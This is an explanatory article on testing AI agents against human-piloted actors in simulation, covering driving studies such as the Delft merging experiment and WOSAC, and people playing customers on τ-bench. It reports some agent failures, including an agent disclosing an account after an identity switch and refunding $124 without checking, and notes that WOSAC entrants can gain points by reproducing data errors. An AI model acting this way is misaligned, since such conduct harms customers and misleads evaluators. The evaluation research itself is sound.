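# Human-piloted actors in simulation as a test of agent behavior

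## What a human-piloted actor is and how the test works

Developers usually test an AI agent in simulation before releasing it to the public. A self-driving program merges onto a virtual highway, a customer-service agent answers requests from invented customers, and a game-playing program plays thousands of matches. The simulation also contains other actors, such as drivers, customers, opponents or teammates. A computer program usually controls them, because programs are cheap and don't get tired, but a person can also control one live with a steering wheel, keyboard or game controller. Whether human control exposes failures that programs miss matters to anyone budgeting for tests, and the evidence comes from driving simulators, customer-service benchmarks, simulated homes and competitive games.

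The *agent under test* is the AI system whose behavior the test examines. An *actor* is any other participant in the simulation that the agent has to deal with, and a *human-piloted actor* is one whose actions a person chooses while the simulation runs. The term is narrower than "human in the loop", which can also cover people who only observe and grade. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) put two prototype AI controllers through exercises adapted from the course that NATS, the British air traffic control company, gives its trainees. Instructors watched and graded the thirty-minute runs, but nobody played the pilots, and the AI controllers sent their instructions to the simulated aircraft through a software interface.

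Human trainees on the same course do meet human-piloted actors. A "pseudo-pilot" answers the controller's radio calls. In NATS's *What is it like to be a pseudo-pilot?* (2015), one of them describes playing up to 20 aircraft at a time, turning spoken instructions into simulator commands, and acting out the strain of an emergency, with cockpit alarms for effect. Partly to save money, the US Federal Aviation Administration (2024) has developed CASPER, an automated substitute that uses speech recognition.

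In its modeling and simulation glossary, the US Department of Defense (1998) calls a simulation "virtual" when real people operate simulated systems and "constructive" when simulated people operate them. According to the glossary, there is no clear line between the categories, and the scheme has no category for simulated people operating real equipment, such as smart vehicles. A test in which a person drives one simulated car and an AI agent drives the other fits both definitions, because one driver is real and the other is simulated.

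### Five kinds of actor in one lane merge

Suppose the agent under test is driving up an on-ramp and has to join the highway before its lane runs out. One other car is slightly behind it in the highway lane. The agent speeds up and edges toward the space in front of that car. The other car's next move depends on who or what is driving it.

An actor in a simulation may be a replayed recording. *Adversarial and Reactive Traffic Entities for Behavior-Realistic Driving Simulation* (Ransiek, Reis and colleagues, 2024) describes an actor's behavior as a function from what it observes to what it does, *a*ₜ = *f*(*o*ₜ), where *o*ₜ is the observation at time *t* and *a*ₜ is the action, such as steering or braking. A recording's actions depend only on the stored trajectory, so the car repeats what a real driver once did in front of some other vehicle. If the agent moves over, the recorded car keeps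 coming at its recorded speed and may drive through the space the agent now occupies, so replay makes human drivers look more aggressive than they are.

A rule-based car does take the agent's position as an input. One standard rule, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), sets a car's acceleration from the distance to the vehicle ahead and the difference in speed. In the setup that *Driving is a Game* (2025) describes, the simulator reads the car's lane from the map, and IDM computes only its movement along the center of that lane. So once the agent counts as the vehicle ahead, the scripted car brakes, however aggressive the cut-in was. It never swerves, and it never closes the gap as an irritated human driver might. Ransiek and colleagues say rule-based traffic tends to be too accommodating, and an agent that forces its way in can score well against it. The term *scripted actor* covers both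 recorded and rule-based cars.

A *learned actor* is a model trained on human behavior, usually to imitate it. *Driving is a Game* uses one that picks each movement from a vocabulary of 1,024 motion tokens derived from recorded driving. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces IDM traffic with cars controlled by a diffusion model, a type of generative network. In the merge, such a car might slow down, hold its speed or move slightly to one side. It is likely to respond poorly to anything rare in the recordings, including strange driving by the agent, because the people in the recordings were mostly reacting to other people. The counterpart in customer-service tests is the *user simulator*, a language model that plays the customer.

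A *learned exploiter* is trained instead to make one particular agent fail. It might match the agent's speed all the way down the ramp so that no gap opens. This training finds real weaknesses, though perhaps no driver would ever trigger them. The exploiter may also fall short of the agent's *exploitability*, which is the most any opponent could gain against it.

A person can do any of these things and can also form an opinion of the other driver. In a merging experiment at Delft University of Technology, one participant decided that cars of a certain color drove dangerously and began overtaking them before they could cause trouble. A scripted actor doesn't adjust to the agent's past behavior in this way unless someone programs it to.

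### The test loop

That experiment, reported in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025), tested an agent that controls a car by predicting how a human driver will respond to its moves. Twenty people took part in pairs, and each person drove 40 merges, half against the other participant and half against the controller. In a merge against the controller, the simulator shows the person the scene, the person acts, the simulator moves both cars, and the agent receives the new positions and acts in turn. This cycle repeats until the merge ends.

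Participants wore virtual-reality headsets that showed the road from the driver's seat. They could turn their heads, but the cars had no rear-view mirrors. When merging, they therefore had to look around or guess, so a near miss may be due as much to the headset as to the agent. Scarì and colleagues also describe an earlier test of the same controller, in which the eight participants saw the road from above, where gaps are easier to judge.

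Delay also matters. The controller ran on a separate computer, and synchronizing the machines over a network may have added small lags and shifted the cars slightly when the drivers took over. At the experiment's 80 km/h limit, a car travels about 22 meters a second, so a lag of a tenth of a second would make the other car appear more than two meters behind its true position.

Each participant had a steering wheel and pedals. Until the merging lane began, cruise control held the speed and participants could only steer, so the experimenters could control the speeds and positions at the start of each encounter. A road sign and a sound then signaled that participants had full control. Participants were not allowed to talk, and they wore noise-cancelling headphones to enforce this. Design choices like these limit what a person can discover about the agent. For example, if drivers can't flash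 their headlights, testing can't reveal that the agent misreads that signal.

Scarì and colleagues told participants to drive as usual and to exceed the speed limit only in critical circumstances. Participants believed they would meet only each other. The researchers concealed the controller partly so that nobody would look for differences between the cars. Each participant had ten practice merges and received a €15 gift card. A crash in a simulator does no real damage, and someone playing an airline customer doesn't miss a real flight, so participants have less reason to insist, double-check or give way than people in the real situation.

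The simulator recorded where drivers looked, who merged first and any collisions, and participants pressed buttons on the wheel to report how safe they felt from moment to moment. *Simulation for All* (2025), a guide to building simulators that several people share, describes eye tracking alongside measurements of brain activity. To explain a failure, a tester also needs a record from the agent. In *Quality Engineering in the Development of an Intelligent Agent*, Halverson, Caisse and colleagues (2020) were developing an agent that operates a remotely piloted aircraft with two human teammates. For each test mission they saved a trace of the agent's actions, the state of the situation and the program's internal events, and compared it with output they knew to be good. Their test teammates were scripts that reused real chat messages from an earlier study, so they could run the same mission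 again after every change to the agent. A live person can't repeat a mission exactly. A developer can save the person's inputs and play them back against the repaired agent, but the recorded inputs won't respond to anything the agent now does differently.

The last step is to decide whether the agent, the user or the test environment was the main cause of each failure. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) used 483 conversations between people playing airline or retail customers and an agent built on the language model GPT-5.2. Another language model labeled the causes, and a researcher reviewed its labels in three batches of 100, drawn from runs with people and with simulators, refining the categories into a list of 16 failure modes. The researcher changed only one label in the third batch, but a reviewer who sees a proposed answer first will probably agree with it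 more often than one who doesn't. The agent succeeded in 61 percent of the runs with people. Users caused 21 percent of the failures, and excluding failures due to users or the environment raises the success rate to 75 percent. Those figures imply that the agent caused only about half of the failures.

Some runs are hard to classify. In one retail conversation, the customer switched identities partway through. The agent accepted the switch, opened the second person's account and listed its orders. The customer's behavior made no sense, but Kantharuban and Mueller classed the run as an agent failure, because an agent should not disclose a person's account to someone who has just used a different identity.

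By contrast, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, read 45 failed conversations between people and an agent built on the older GPT-4o, and blamed the user alone for 62 percent of them. The agents and tasks differed, which may account for much of the gap between 62 percent and 21 percent. But the two teams also had no common standard for when a vague customer is at fault and when the agent should have cleared up the vagueness.

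### Behaving normally and trying to make the agent fail

The person driving the other car can be asked either to drive as they normally would or to make the agent fail. Both tasks may use the same scene and controls, but they call for different participants and support different conclusions.

When a test covers normal behavior, the participants should resemble the people the agent will meet. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 crowd workers aged 18 to 80 and gave each a written customer goal to pursue. Seshadri and colleagues recruited by country, dialect and age, and found that the same agent succeeded in 50.6 percent of tasks with American speakers of Standard American English and in 39.4 percent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Such a test estimates how often the agent fails with people like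 its participants. The estimate's precision depends on the sample size, and its relevance to deployment depends on how closely the simulator matches the real setting.

A person whose job is to make the agent fail doesn't need to behave like a typical person. Skill, patience and motivation matter more, and a bonus for each distinct failure could provide the motivation. It also helps to use a *frozen agent*, one that does not learn during the test, so that testers can keep exploiting a weakness once they find it. Causing a failure proves that it is possible, but if a determined driver causes 30 crashes in 100 merges, nobody can infer how often the agent would crash on an ordinary morning. Finding no failures is weaker evidence, since it shows only that these people found none in the time they had. Ransiek and colleagues make a similar distinction among programs, between reactive traffic, which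 should respond as people do, and adversarial traffic, which should provoke dangerous but realistic encounters.

In practice the jobs overlap. A bored participant who starts testing the other car has changed jobs without telling anyone. Ordinary people are also not always honest, so they can expose failures without a red team. In an airline conversation that Kantharuban and Mueller reproduce, the customer asserted that the airline had cancelled the flight, and the agent refunded $124 without checking the flight's status. The purpose of a study also affects which data researchers keep. Scarì and colleagues counted 14 collisions, then excluded them from the rest of their analysis as extreme cases. That is reasonable when the subject is typical merging, but someone looking for failures would have started with those collisions.

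### The paired comparison and unique yield

To learn whether human actors add anything, a tester has to keep the agent, the tasks and the scoring fixed and change only the kind of actor. This is called a *paired comparison*. Zhou and colleagues did this with τ-bench, a set of airline and retail tasks in which a language model ordinarily plays the customer. They had people play the customer instead.

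Such a comparison can reveal a difference in the success rate, the set of failure modes, or both. A *failure mode* is a repeatable kind of situation in which the agent does the wrong thing, as opposed to one bad outcome. Success rates are much easier to collect, but the same change in the simulation can raise one agent's rate and lower another's. *MDG* (2025) lists scores for several driving planners on the nuPlan benchmark, first with replayed traffic and then with reactive traffic. One planner fell from 89.87 to 82.80, another barely changed, from 92.84 to 92.12, and a simple planner based on IDM rose from 75.60 to 77.33. A developer can't tell from these scores which situations the planners got wrong.

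A fixed scoring rule does not guarantee a fair comparison either. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) describes a study by Hagedorn and colleagues, who replaced IDM traffic with learned traffic and found that planners' scores fell by different amounts and their ranking changed. The paper attributes part of that shift to scoring rules that reward a planner for staying close to the human driver's recorded behavior. The more the traffic reacts, the harder it is to follow the recording, so a planner loses points even if it drives well.

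*Unique yield* is the set of failure modes found with human-piloted actors but not with any other kind of actor tried, so it directly measures what people add. If *H* is the set found with people, and *S*, *L* and *X* are the sets found with scripted actors, learned imitators and learned exploiters, then the unique yield is *H* \ (*S* ∪ *L* ∪ *X*).

An invented example shows why it can differ from the success rate. Suppose a merging agent completes 90 of 100 merges against a mixture of programs and 90 of 100 against people. The 10 failures in each set might be distributed as follows.

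| Failure mode (invented data) | Failures with programs | Failures with people |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at the end of the ramp when no gap opens | 6 | 5 |
| Cuts in too close ahead of a fast car | 4 | 0 |
| Brakes when the other driver brakes to let it in, until both cars nearly stop | 0 | 3 |
| Pulls out after a driver has opened a gap and begun to close it again | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

The success rates are equal, but only the people exposed the mutual braking and the closing gap. A tester who compared only success rates would conclude that people had added nothing. The programs were still needed, because a team that replaced them with people would have missed the dangerous cut-in.

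Kantharuban and Mueller report a similar real case. In one configuration, the agent succeeded 56 percent of the time with RealUserSim, a user simulator that plays customers from profiles extracted from real conversations. This was fairly close to its 61 percent success rate with people. But the simulated customers caused 59 percent of the failures in their conversations, while real customers caused 21 percent in theirs. Excluding failures caused by users and the environment brings both success rates to 75 percent, but the mix of the agent's own errors still differs by 0.27, on a scale from 0 (the same mix) to 1 (no overlap).

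One weakness of unique yield is that it depends on which programs the tester tried. *LLM-based Human-like Traffic Simulation for Self-driving Tests* (2025) gave simulated drivers a range of human-like styles and exposed up to 68 percent more hidden failures in driving models than conventional testing did. If human-piloted actors had been compared only with the conventional tests, some of those failures could have been counted as found only by people. Adding another kind of actor to the comparison can reduce the unique yield but not increase it. Chance also affects the result. A failure that occurs in 2 percent of runs will be absent from a batch of 100 about 13 percent of the time, so a failure mode seen only with people may not have come up yet with the programs. The count also depends on how finely the tester sorts failures, and can range from zero, if they all fall into one category such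 as "bad merge," to every failure, if each crash gets its own category.

A lower success rate with people does not necessarily mean that they exposed new weaknesses in the agent. The people, the headset or the network may have caused the failures, or a failure that programs had already exposed may just occur more often. Seshadri and colleagues chose tasks on which the agent's success rate with a simulated customer averaged about 50 percent. With American participants, it was 45.2 percent. The team examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and found the agent alone at fault in 48.9 percent of those with simulated customers and 24.5 percent of those with people. If those shares held across all failures, the agent was solely at fault in about 24 of every 100 runs with simulated customers and about 13 of every 100 with people. Including runs in which the agent and customer shared the blame,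 the figures are roughly 26 and 20. The samples are small and the arithmetic is rough, but these estimates suggest that the agent was at fault less often with people, despite its lower success rate.

The mix of errors also differed. Wrong or missing information in the agent's replies was more common with simulated customers, while unnecessary actions were more common with people. But all four error types that Seshadri and colleagues counted occurred with both, so at that level of detail the human customers revealed no additional types of error.

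## Human drivers and pedestrians facing automated vehicles

People can play airline customers from any computer, but to meet an automated car in simulation, they need controls, a view of the road and a second vehicle simulated in sync with their own. Some researchers link several driving simulators over a network so that more than one person can drive, and others combine virtual-reality headsets with motion capture so that people can take part as pedestrians. Researchers have learned much more from these studies about how people behave around automated cars than about which mistakes the cars make.

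### Linked simulators and virtual crosswalks

According to *Multi-Source Human-in-the-Loop Digital Twin Testbed for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026), most tests with a live driver have only one, and programs control everything else on the road. Their testbed at Tsinghua University puts four human drivers and four automated cars into a single line of traffic. Three of the eight cars are miniatures driving around a 1:14 scale model, and the other five exist only in software. A server merges their positions into one scene, so a miniature can brake for a virtual car. Three of the drivers used gaming wheels and pedals, and the fourth sat in a commercial simulator with a full driver's cabin on a moving platform.

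The automated cars ran cooperative adaptive cruise control, which sets a car's acceleration based on the distance to the car ahead and the speeds of that car and the lead car. In one experiment, the lead car slowed from about 10 km/h to about 1 km/h, stayed there for 20 seconds and sped up again. Three collisions occurred, even though the drivers knew about the speed changes in advance and the researchers had advised them to drive conservatively. Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that the cruise control offers limited safety in mixed traffic. They may be right, but in the companion experiment, which had a milder change of speed, the automated cars damped the disturbance while the human drivers amplified it, so people may have caused some or all of the crashes. People sat in the same four seats throughout, so we can't tell from these experiments whether programmed drivers would have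 crashed too.

A human pedestrian needs more equipment than a human driver. *Insertion of real agents behaviors in CARLA autonomous driving simulator* (Martín Serrano, Fernández Llorca and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which a person wearing a headset and motion sensors walks around an empty area while a virtual body copies the movements in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. CARLA has no sound, so the team added engine noise, footsteps and birdsong. For a later version, described in *Realistic pedestrian behaviour in the CARLA simulator using VR and mocap* (Martín Serrano, Fernández Llorca and colleagues, 2023), the team recreated a real crosswalk on a university campus. Participants stood at the curb while a car approached, and they crossed when they thought it was safe. A strip of lights on the front of the car could signal what the car was going to do.

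During the live run, the car braked or drove on according to a program the experimenters had chosen beforehand, not in response to what it detected. Simulating its cameras, radar and laser scanner takes so much computing power that the scene would have updated only twice a second. The team therefore removed the sensors while the person was walking, recorded the session, and played it back later with the sensors in place. The playback can show that a detection system overlooks someone who hesitates at the curb, but not what that person would do next, because they had finished crossing before the sensors came on.

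The simulator also lacks real danger, and some of the six people who tried the 2022 version did not feel threatened by the prospect of being run over. Many of the 18 people who tried the 2023 version thought the street looked real, but the car was less convincing. Its braking seemed too cautious to be threatening, and its movement made it hard to tell where it would stop. People might therefore step out early because they weren't afraid, or wait because they couldn't judge the braking. The picture was also coarser than natural vision. The headset can refresh its display 90 times a second, but the simulator supplied only about 18 new frames a second. Finding out whether people cross virtual streets as they cross real ones requires measurements outside the laboratory.

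### The Delft merging study

The Delft merging experiment by Scarì and colleagues gave people much more exposure to a working controller than earlier studies had. Each of the 20 participants met the controller 20 times, believing that their partner was always driving the other car. In one earlier study, 24 participants met an automated car at an intersection only three times each.

The ten pairs were mostly students and researchers at the university, with an average age of about 26. Everyone drove ten merges in each of four situations, starting on either the highway or the ramp, with either their partner or the controller driving the other car. The controller was based on an influential design by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues. To make it work in the simulator, the Delft team gave it a more realistic model of how a car steers, changed its acceleration and steering limits, and retuned the weights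 that balance its goals, such as safety and speed. Some of its faults may therefore come from the retuning.

Participants on the highway collided twice with a human driver and five times with the controller. Participants on the ramp collided once with a human driver and six times with the controller. Scarì and colleagues count 200 trials in each situation, so the collision rates were about 1 percent with a human driver and 3 percent with the controller. The difference is not statistically significant, and distinguishing such low rates would take many more merges.

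Those percentages may overstate the gap. A merge between two participants puts one of them on the highway and the other on the ramp, so it appears in the trial counts for both situations. Twenty people driving 20 merges each produce 200 separate encounters when they drive against one another, but 400 when they drive against the controller. The researchers can't have counted each crash between humans twice, because the total, three, is odd. The crash rate is therefore 1.5 percent between humans (3 in 200 encounters) and 2.75 percent with the controller (11 in 400).

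The car already on the highway usually stayed in front, whoever was driving. But participants coming from the ramp merged ahead of the controller significantly less often than they merged ahead of a person (*p* = 0.024). Eye tracking showed that people in both lanes spent significantly more time looking at the other car when the controller was driving it, which Scarì and colleagues interpret as a sign of heavier mental workload. Drivers who interacted with the controller also reported feeling safe less often, and unsafe more often, at the moment the merging car crossed the lane marking.

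Afterward, 13 of the 20 participants said that cars of different colors had behaved differently. The controller's cars were green and gray, and the humans' were yellow and blue. One participant thought the green car "didn't know what he wanted to do", and others described abrupt changes of speed or reckless driving. The questionnaire asked about colors directly, which may have led some people to find differences they hadn't noticed while driving. But the complaints were about the controller's cars, and they agree with the eye tracking. Scarì and colleagues point out that someone looking only at collisions and merging order would have concluded that the controller merged about as well as a person.

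Because the 14 collisions were excluded from further analysis, a reader looking for failures learns that 11 crashes happened with the controller but almost nothing about how. Either the controller or the participant may have accelerated when they should have yielded. The six ramp crashes could be one mistake repeated six times or six unrelated mistakes, so readers can't tell how many failure modes there were. The exclusion may also inflate the controller's perceived safety, since a person who has just crashed is unlikely to report feeling safe.

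The participants' comments are more useful as leads. A developer could search the recordings for merges in which the controller switched between accelerating and braking, and see how many ended badly. The comments also suggest that people adjusted to the controller as they went. Of the 13 who noticed a difference, five said they took the initiative, for example by speeding up to get ahead, and seven said they became more cautious. Cautious drivers can hide a weakness in the controller, because one that cuts people off will cause fewer crashes once drivers have learned to hang back. The crash rate over 20 encounters combines results from drivers who knew nothing about the controller with results from drivers who had learned to keep their distance.

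The experiment kept the human drivers and varied whether they met the controller or another person, so it shows how the controller differs from a person. For a paired comparison of actors, the team would also have had to run the controller against programmed drivers, to test whether human drivers reveal more about it than programmed ones do.

### How two people settle a merge

Programmed drivers would probably not have been a fair substitute for human ones. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes replayed cars as too aggressive and rule-based cars as too accommodating. Neither can negotiate, and experiments with two human drivers help explain why.

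Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, had nine pairs of people drive 110 merges each. Participants saw from above two roads that joined at a single point, and neither driver had right of way. They had pedals but couldn't steer. Both cars came out of a tunnel on a collision course, in one of 11 combinations of position and speed, and the drivers' task was to keep their starting speed without crashing. The steering wheel vibrated when they strayed from that speed. After a crash, they had to wait 20 seconds, which was longer than the merge took.

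In most of the merges that ended safely, one driver sped up and the other slowed down as soon as they gained control. They had evidently reached the same view of who should go first while watching the cars in the tunnel. Temperament mattered less than one might expect, since in five of the ten situations where one car had an advantage, the same side went first every time in every pair.

A replayed car can't negotiate with the agent under test because it can't respond to what the agent does. Suppose the recorded driver slowed down to let another car in, and the agent, now driving that other car, slows down too. Two people would notice and sort it out, but the replayed car slows down as recorded even though the agent isn't moving in. A car driven by the Intelligent Driver Model does react, but too late, because it responds only to the vehicle ahead. By the time the agent counts as that vehicle,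 human drivers would usually have settled who goes first.

The pedal data also count against more sophisticated driver models. Many of these assume that a driver continuously chooses the best acceleration. The people in the experiment instead picked a level of acceleration, held it, and changed it abruptly when something prompted a new decision, so graphs of their speed look like a row of triangles. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that drivers settle for a plan that is good enough and keep it until it stops working. They cite work by Sadigh's group, whose controller the Delft team adapted, as an example of modeling that assumes continuous optimization. The mismatch between that assumption and how people drive could be one reason why participants found the controller hard to read, though neither study tests the connection. A controller that edges forward and watches for a reaction might get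 none because the other driver is still following an earlier plan.

The same researchers then built simulated drivers that work more like the people they had observed. In *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023), each simulated driver estimates the risk of collision from its own plan and its belief about where the other car is going, which is based on that car's movements. The driver makes a new plan when the risk rises above a personal threshold, or when it has stayed low for a while and normal driving can resume. After the researchers fitted the thresholds to the 18 participants, the model crashed in 29 of 990 merges, compared with 28 for the participants.

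The match is very close, although the researchers compared the model with the same drivers they had used to fit it. It also hides a difference in what went wrong. In one situation, a simulated driver sped up, then changed its plan and braked, but the other car had already begun braking in response to the first move. The simulated driver came to a complete stop in two of ten runs. Human drivers also changed their minds partway through, but they either crashed or recovered with a smaller change of speed, and none stopped completely. A developer who tested an agent against these simulated drivers would see standoffs that people didn't produce, and couldn't detect this problem from the crash totals.

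The human data also have limits. Participants met the same partner 110 times, so they may have learned that person's habits, and they viewed the scene from above, which makes speeds easier to judge. Their crash rate was 2.8 percent, nearly double the 1.5 percent for pairs of humans in the headset study, but the two studies used different scenes, controls and instructions. A crash rate from a simulator therefore means little without the rate for human drivers in the same scene.

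### Learned traffic and its realism score

A model trained on enough recorded driving might pick up these habits without anyone having to describe them. To compare such models, researchers at the self-driving car company Waymo set up the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, or WOSAC, in 2023. Entrants receive about one second of recorded traffic, with up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and simulate the next eight seconds. Montali and colleagues define realistic actors as ones that match the distribution of what happens in real driving. The ideal measure would be the average

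−(1/*N*) Σ log *q*(*future* | *past*)

over *N* recorded scenes, where *q* is the probability that the simulator assigns to what really happened next. A lower value is better, because it means that the simulator treats the real outcome as likely.

WOSAC approximates how probable the recorded behavior is under an entrant's simulation, because nobody can compute that probability directly for dozens of road users at once. Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* describes the procedure. The entrant simulates each scene 32 times. For each road user, the scoring program makes histograms of features such as speed, acceleration and distance to the nearest object, then looks up how probable the recorded values are under those histograms. It averages the results over time and over road users, then combines nine measures into one weighted score. On a set of scenes without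 crashes, a policy that moved at random scored 0.454, and the real recording, copied 32 times, scored 0.820. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that SUMO, a rule-based traffic simulator, scored 0.653 on the 2024 challenge, below the best learned actors.

Collisions and driving off the road account for half of the score's total weight, but the score records only whether such an event occurred in each simulated run. When Cornelisse added one false collision to every run of the real recording, the score fell from 0.82 to 0.57. Adding a collision at every moment of a single run barely changed the score. The score also doesn't account for timing. A driver who brakes a second late can have the same histogram of accelerations as one who brakes on time, though in a merge that delay may cause a crash.

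The recordings also contain errors. In a sample of 5,000 scenes, 4.2 percent of the recorded trajectories appeared to include a collision and 16.3 percent appeared to leave the road. Cornelisse attributes the collisions almost entirely to faulty labels. A policy that copied the recorded trajectories exactly, but with every collision and off-road event removed, scored 0.72, which would have placed it 35th of 36 on the leaderboard. Entrants can therefore gain points by reproducing mistakes in the data, and some now train on the score directly. *RLFTSim* (2026), for example, fine-tunes learned actors with the WOSAC score as the reward.

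For testing an agent, I would expect the lack of counterfactuals to matter more than any of this.

A recording shows how drivers responded to what the recorded cars did. It can't show how they would have responded if one of those cars had cut in late or stopped for no reason, and testing a faulty agent requires realistic responses to such moves. Entrants must build their traffic so that a tester can insert any driving program, but a high score is no evidence that the traffic reacts to a strange program as people would.

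Newer work fills some of the other gaps. WOSAC scores only selected road users, so *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds rates of collisions, off-road driving and traffic violations for all moving road users. Hu, Yu and colleagues observe in *A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles* (2026) that dangerous encounters take up a small part of most trajectories, so a model can follow recorded paths accurately and still get those encounters wrong. Earlier models also receive the positions of all nearby vehicles, and may brake for a car that a human driver couldn't see behind a building. Hu and colleagues hide such vehicles from their simulated driver.

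Hu and colleagues then compared their model's encounters with real ones at an intersection, using five measures that include the time left before a collision and how long a driver spends adjusting speed. The gap between the simulated and real distributions was 40 to 87 percent smaller than for SMART, a leading learned model. Some of that gain is to be expected, because they had used the same five measures as training rewards. They compared the model only with recordings, so a live driver might still find its reactions odd.

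Asking people is another way to judge realism. In *How to Evaluate Human-likeness of Interaction-aware Driver Models*, Woo and Ahn (2024) linked two simulators and recorded cars cutting in front of a human driver. They showed the videos to 92 people and asked whether a human was driving the car that cut in. When a human was, 69 percent said yes, compared with 74 percent for a program that optimizes its decisions in advance, 63 percent for one based on game theory and 35 percent for a rule-based one. Viewers couldn't reliably tell the first two programs from a person. When participants in a small trial drove the other car themselves, 75 percent recognized the human as human, and 62.5 percent took each of those two programs for one. The trial was too small to show that driving improves people's judgment, but Woo and Ahn believe differences are easier to feel while driving than to see in a video.

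### The same driving program in different traffic

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a paired comparison, though without live drivers. It tests several driving programs on 10,000 scenes, first surrounded by copies of themselves and then by replayed human traffic. Some of the programs had learned by self-play, driving among copies of themselves in simulation. Others had also received a small amount of human driving data to keep their driving similar to that of humans. The imitation model is a version of SMART.

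| Driving program | Collisions with copies of itself | Collisions with replayed people | Collisions with replayed people that the program caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model, 52 days of human data | 6.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| Self-play only | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Self-play plus 30 minutes of human data | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Self-play plus 30 hours of human data | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% |

The last program had essentially no collisions with copies of itself but still collided with replayed cars in 1.4 percent of scenes. Copies share conventions, so they can avoid collisions with each other even if those conventions would confuse a person. Replay exposes such problems, but it also creates false ones because the replayed cars don't brake for the program. With 30 minutes of human data, the program was at fault in only about a third of its collisions with replayed traffic. Cornelisse and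 colleagues also describe a test with rule-based traffic and argue that each setting tests for a different kind of failure. However, they mainly report rates, which don't identify the situations that a program handles badly.

None of these studies ran the same driving controller against both live people and learned actors and listed the failures from each, so they don't show which failure modes only human drivers expose. The Delft experiment would be a reasonable place to start that comparison. Its controller could face learned drivers from the same starting positions, and a reviewer who didn't know which crashes involved people could sort all of them by cause. There are only 11 crashes with human drivers to sort, so the first list would be short and would need to include near misses.

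## People playing customers of language-model agents

A person needs only a chat window to play a customer, so researchers can practically run the comparison that the driving studies lack. In 2026, two teams ran paired comparisons on τ-bench, with people in place of the simulated customers. In both studies, the agent generally did worse with people. People may have exposed weaknesses that simulated customers don't, or they may have forgotten part of what they were supposed to ask for.

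### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on invented customer-service problems, 115 at an online shop and 50 at an airline. The customer receives written instructions that the agent never sees, so the agent has to find out what the customer wants by asking. The agent receives a written company policy and tools for looking up and changing database records.

In one retail task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no clicky keyboard that is also full-size and backlit, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. After the conversation, a program compares the database with the single correct final state and searches the agent's messages for any information the customer was meant to receive. The score is

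reward = *d* × *o*,

where *d* is 1 if the database is right and *o* is 1 if the agent supplied the information; otherwise each is 0. A friendly, efficient conversation that ends with the wrong keyboard therefore scores 0. So does one in which the customer forgot the condition about the keyboard and the agent did exactly as asked.

Yao and colleagues also introduced a reliability measure called pass^*k*, which is the probability that an agent completes the same task in all of *k* attempts. An agent that succeeds on a task 80 percent of the time has a pass^4 of 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. Simulated customers suit this measure because they can make the same request many times.

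Zhou and colleagues had people play the customer. Each participant saw the instructions next to a chat window, typed as the customer, entered a stop command when the task seemed finished, and then answered a survey. The 451 participants held 495 conversations, three for each of the 165 tasks, with an agent built on GPT-5.2. Then 31 language models played the customer in the same tasks with the same agent.

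### What changed with people in the customer's seat

The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8 percent with the most favorable one. Sampling error alone can't explain that 14-point gap, since the human figure has a margin of error of roughly four points. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users or sound human than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions, not to their realism.

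The researchers compared the customers' behavior in four areas: communication style, how much information they gave, how they handled uncertainty, and how they reacted when things went wrong. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the researchers' similarity formula to the table's figures. UserLM-8B is one of the four specially trained models.

| Customer behavior | People | Simulated customer | Similarity out of 100 |
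|---|---|---|---|
| Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) | 6.7 |
| Messages with "please", "thanks" or similar | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) | 47.6 |
| Order numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) | 70.3 |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) | 66.7 |
| Messages expressing certainty | 1.0% | 10.6% (UserLM-8B) | 17.2 |
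| Messages changing strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) | 61.1 |

People also used more accusing language than simulated customers did. A participant might write "This is ridiculous" where a simulated customer would politely suggest trying another email address. However, the reaction counts come from applying word lists to every customer message, so they include changes of strategy unrelated to any mistake by the agent.

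The formula is the Sørensen–Dice coefficient. If *M* is the simulator's figure for some behavior and *H* is the human figure, then

Dice = 100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*).

For short messages, the formula gives 100 × 2 × 1.0 / (1.0 + 29.0), or about 6.7. Only the ratio of the two figures matters, so rare habits count as much as common ones. A simulator that does something in 0.1 percent of messages when people do it in 0.2 percent scores 66.7, the same as one that does it in 30 percent when people do it in 60 percent. The formula also compares averages, so a simulator could score well even if all its customers behaved like one average person.

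Zhou and colleagues then checked whether the agent succeeded equally often with both kinds of customer on tasks of similar difficulty. They sorted the tasks into five bands according to the agent's average success rate across all the simulators, and calculated

ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |*p*_sim(*b*) − *p*_people(*b*)|,

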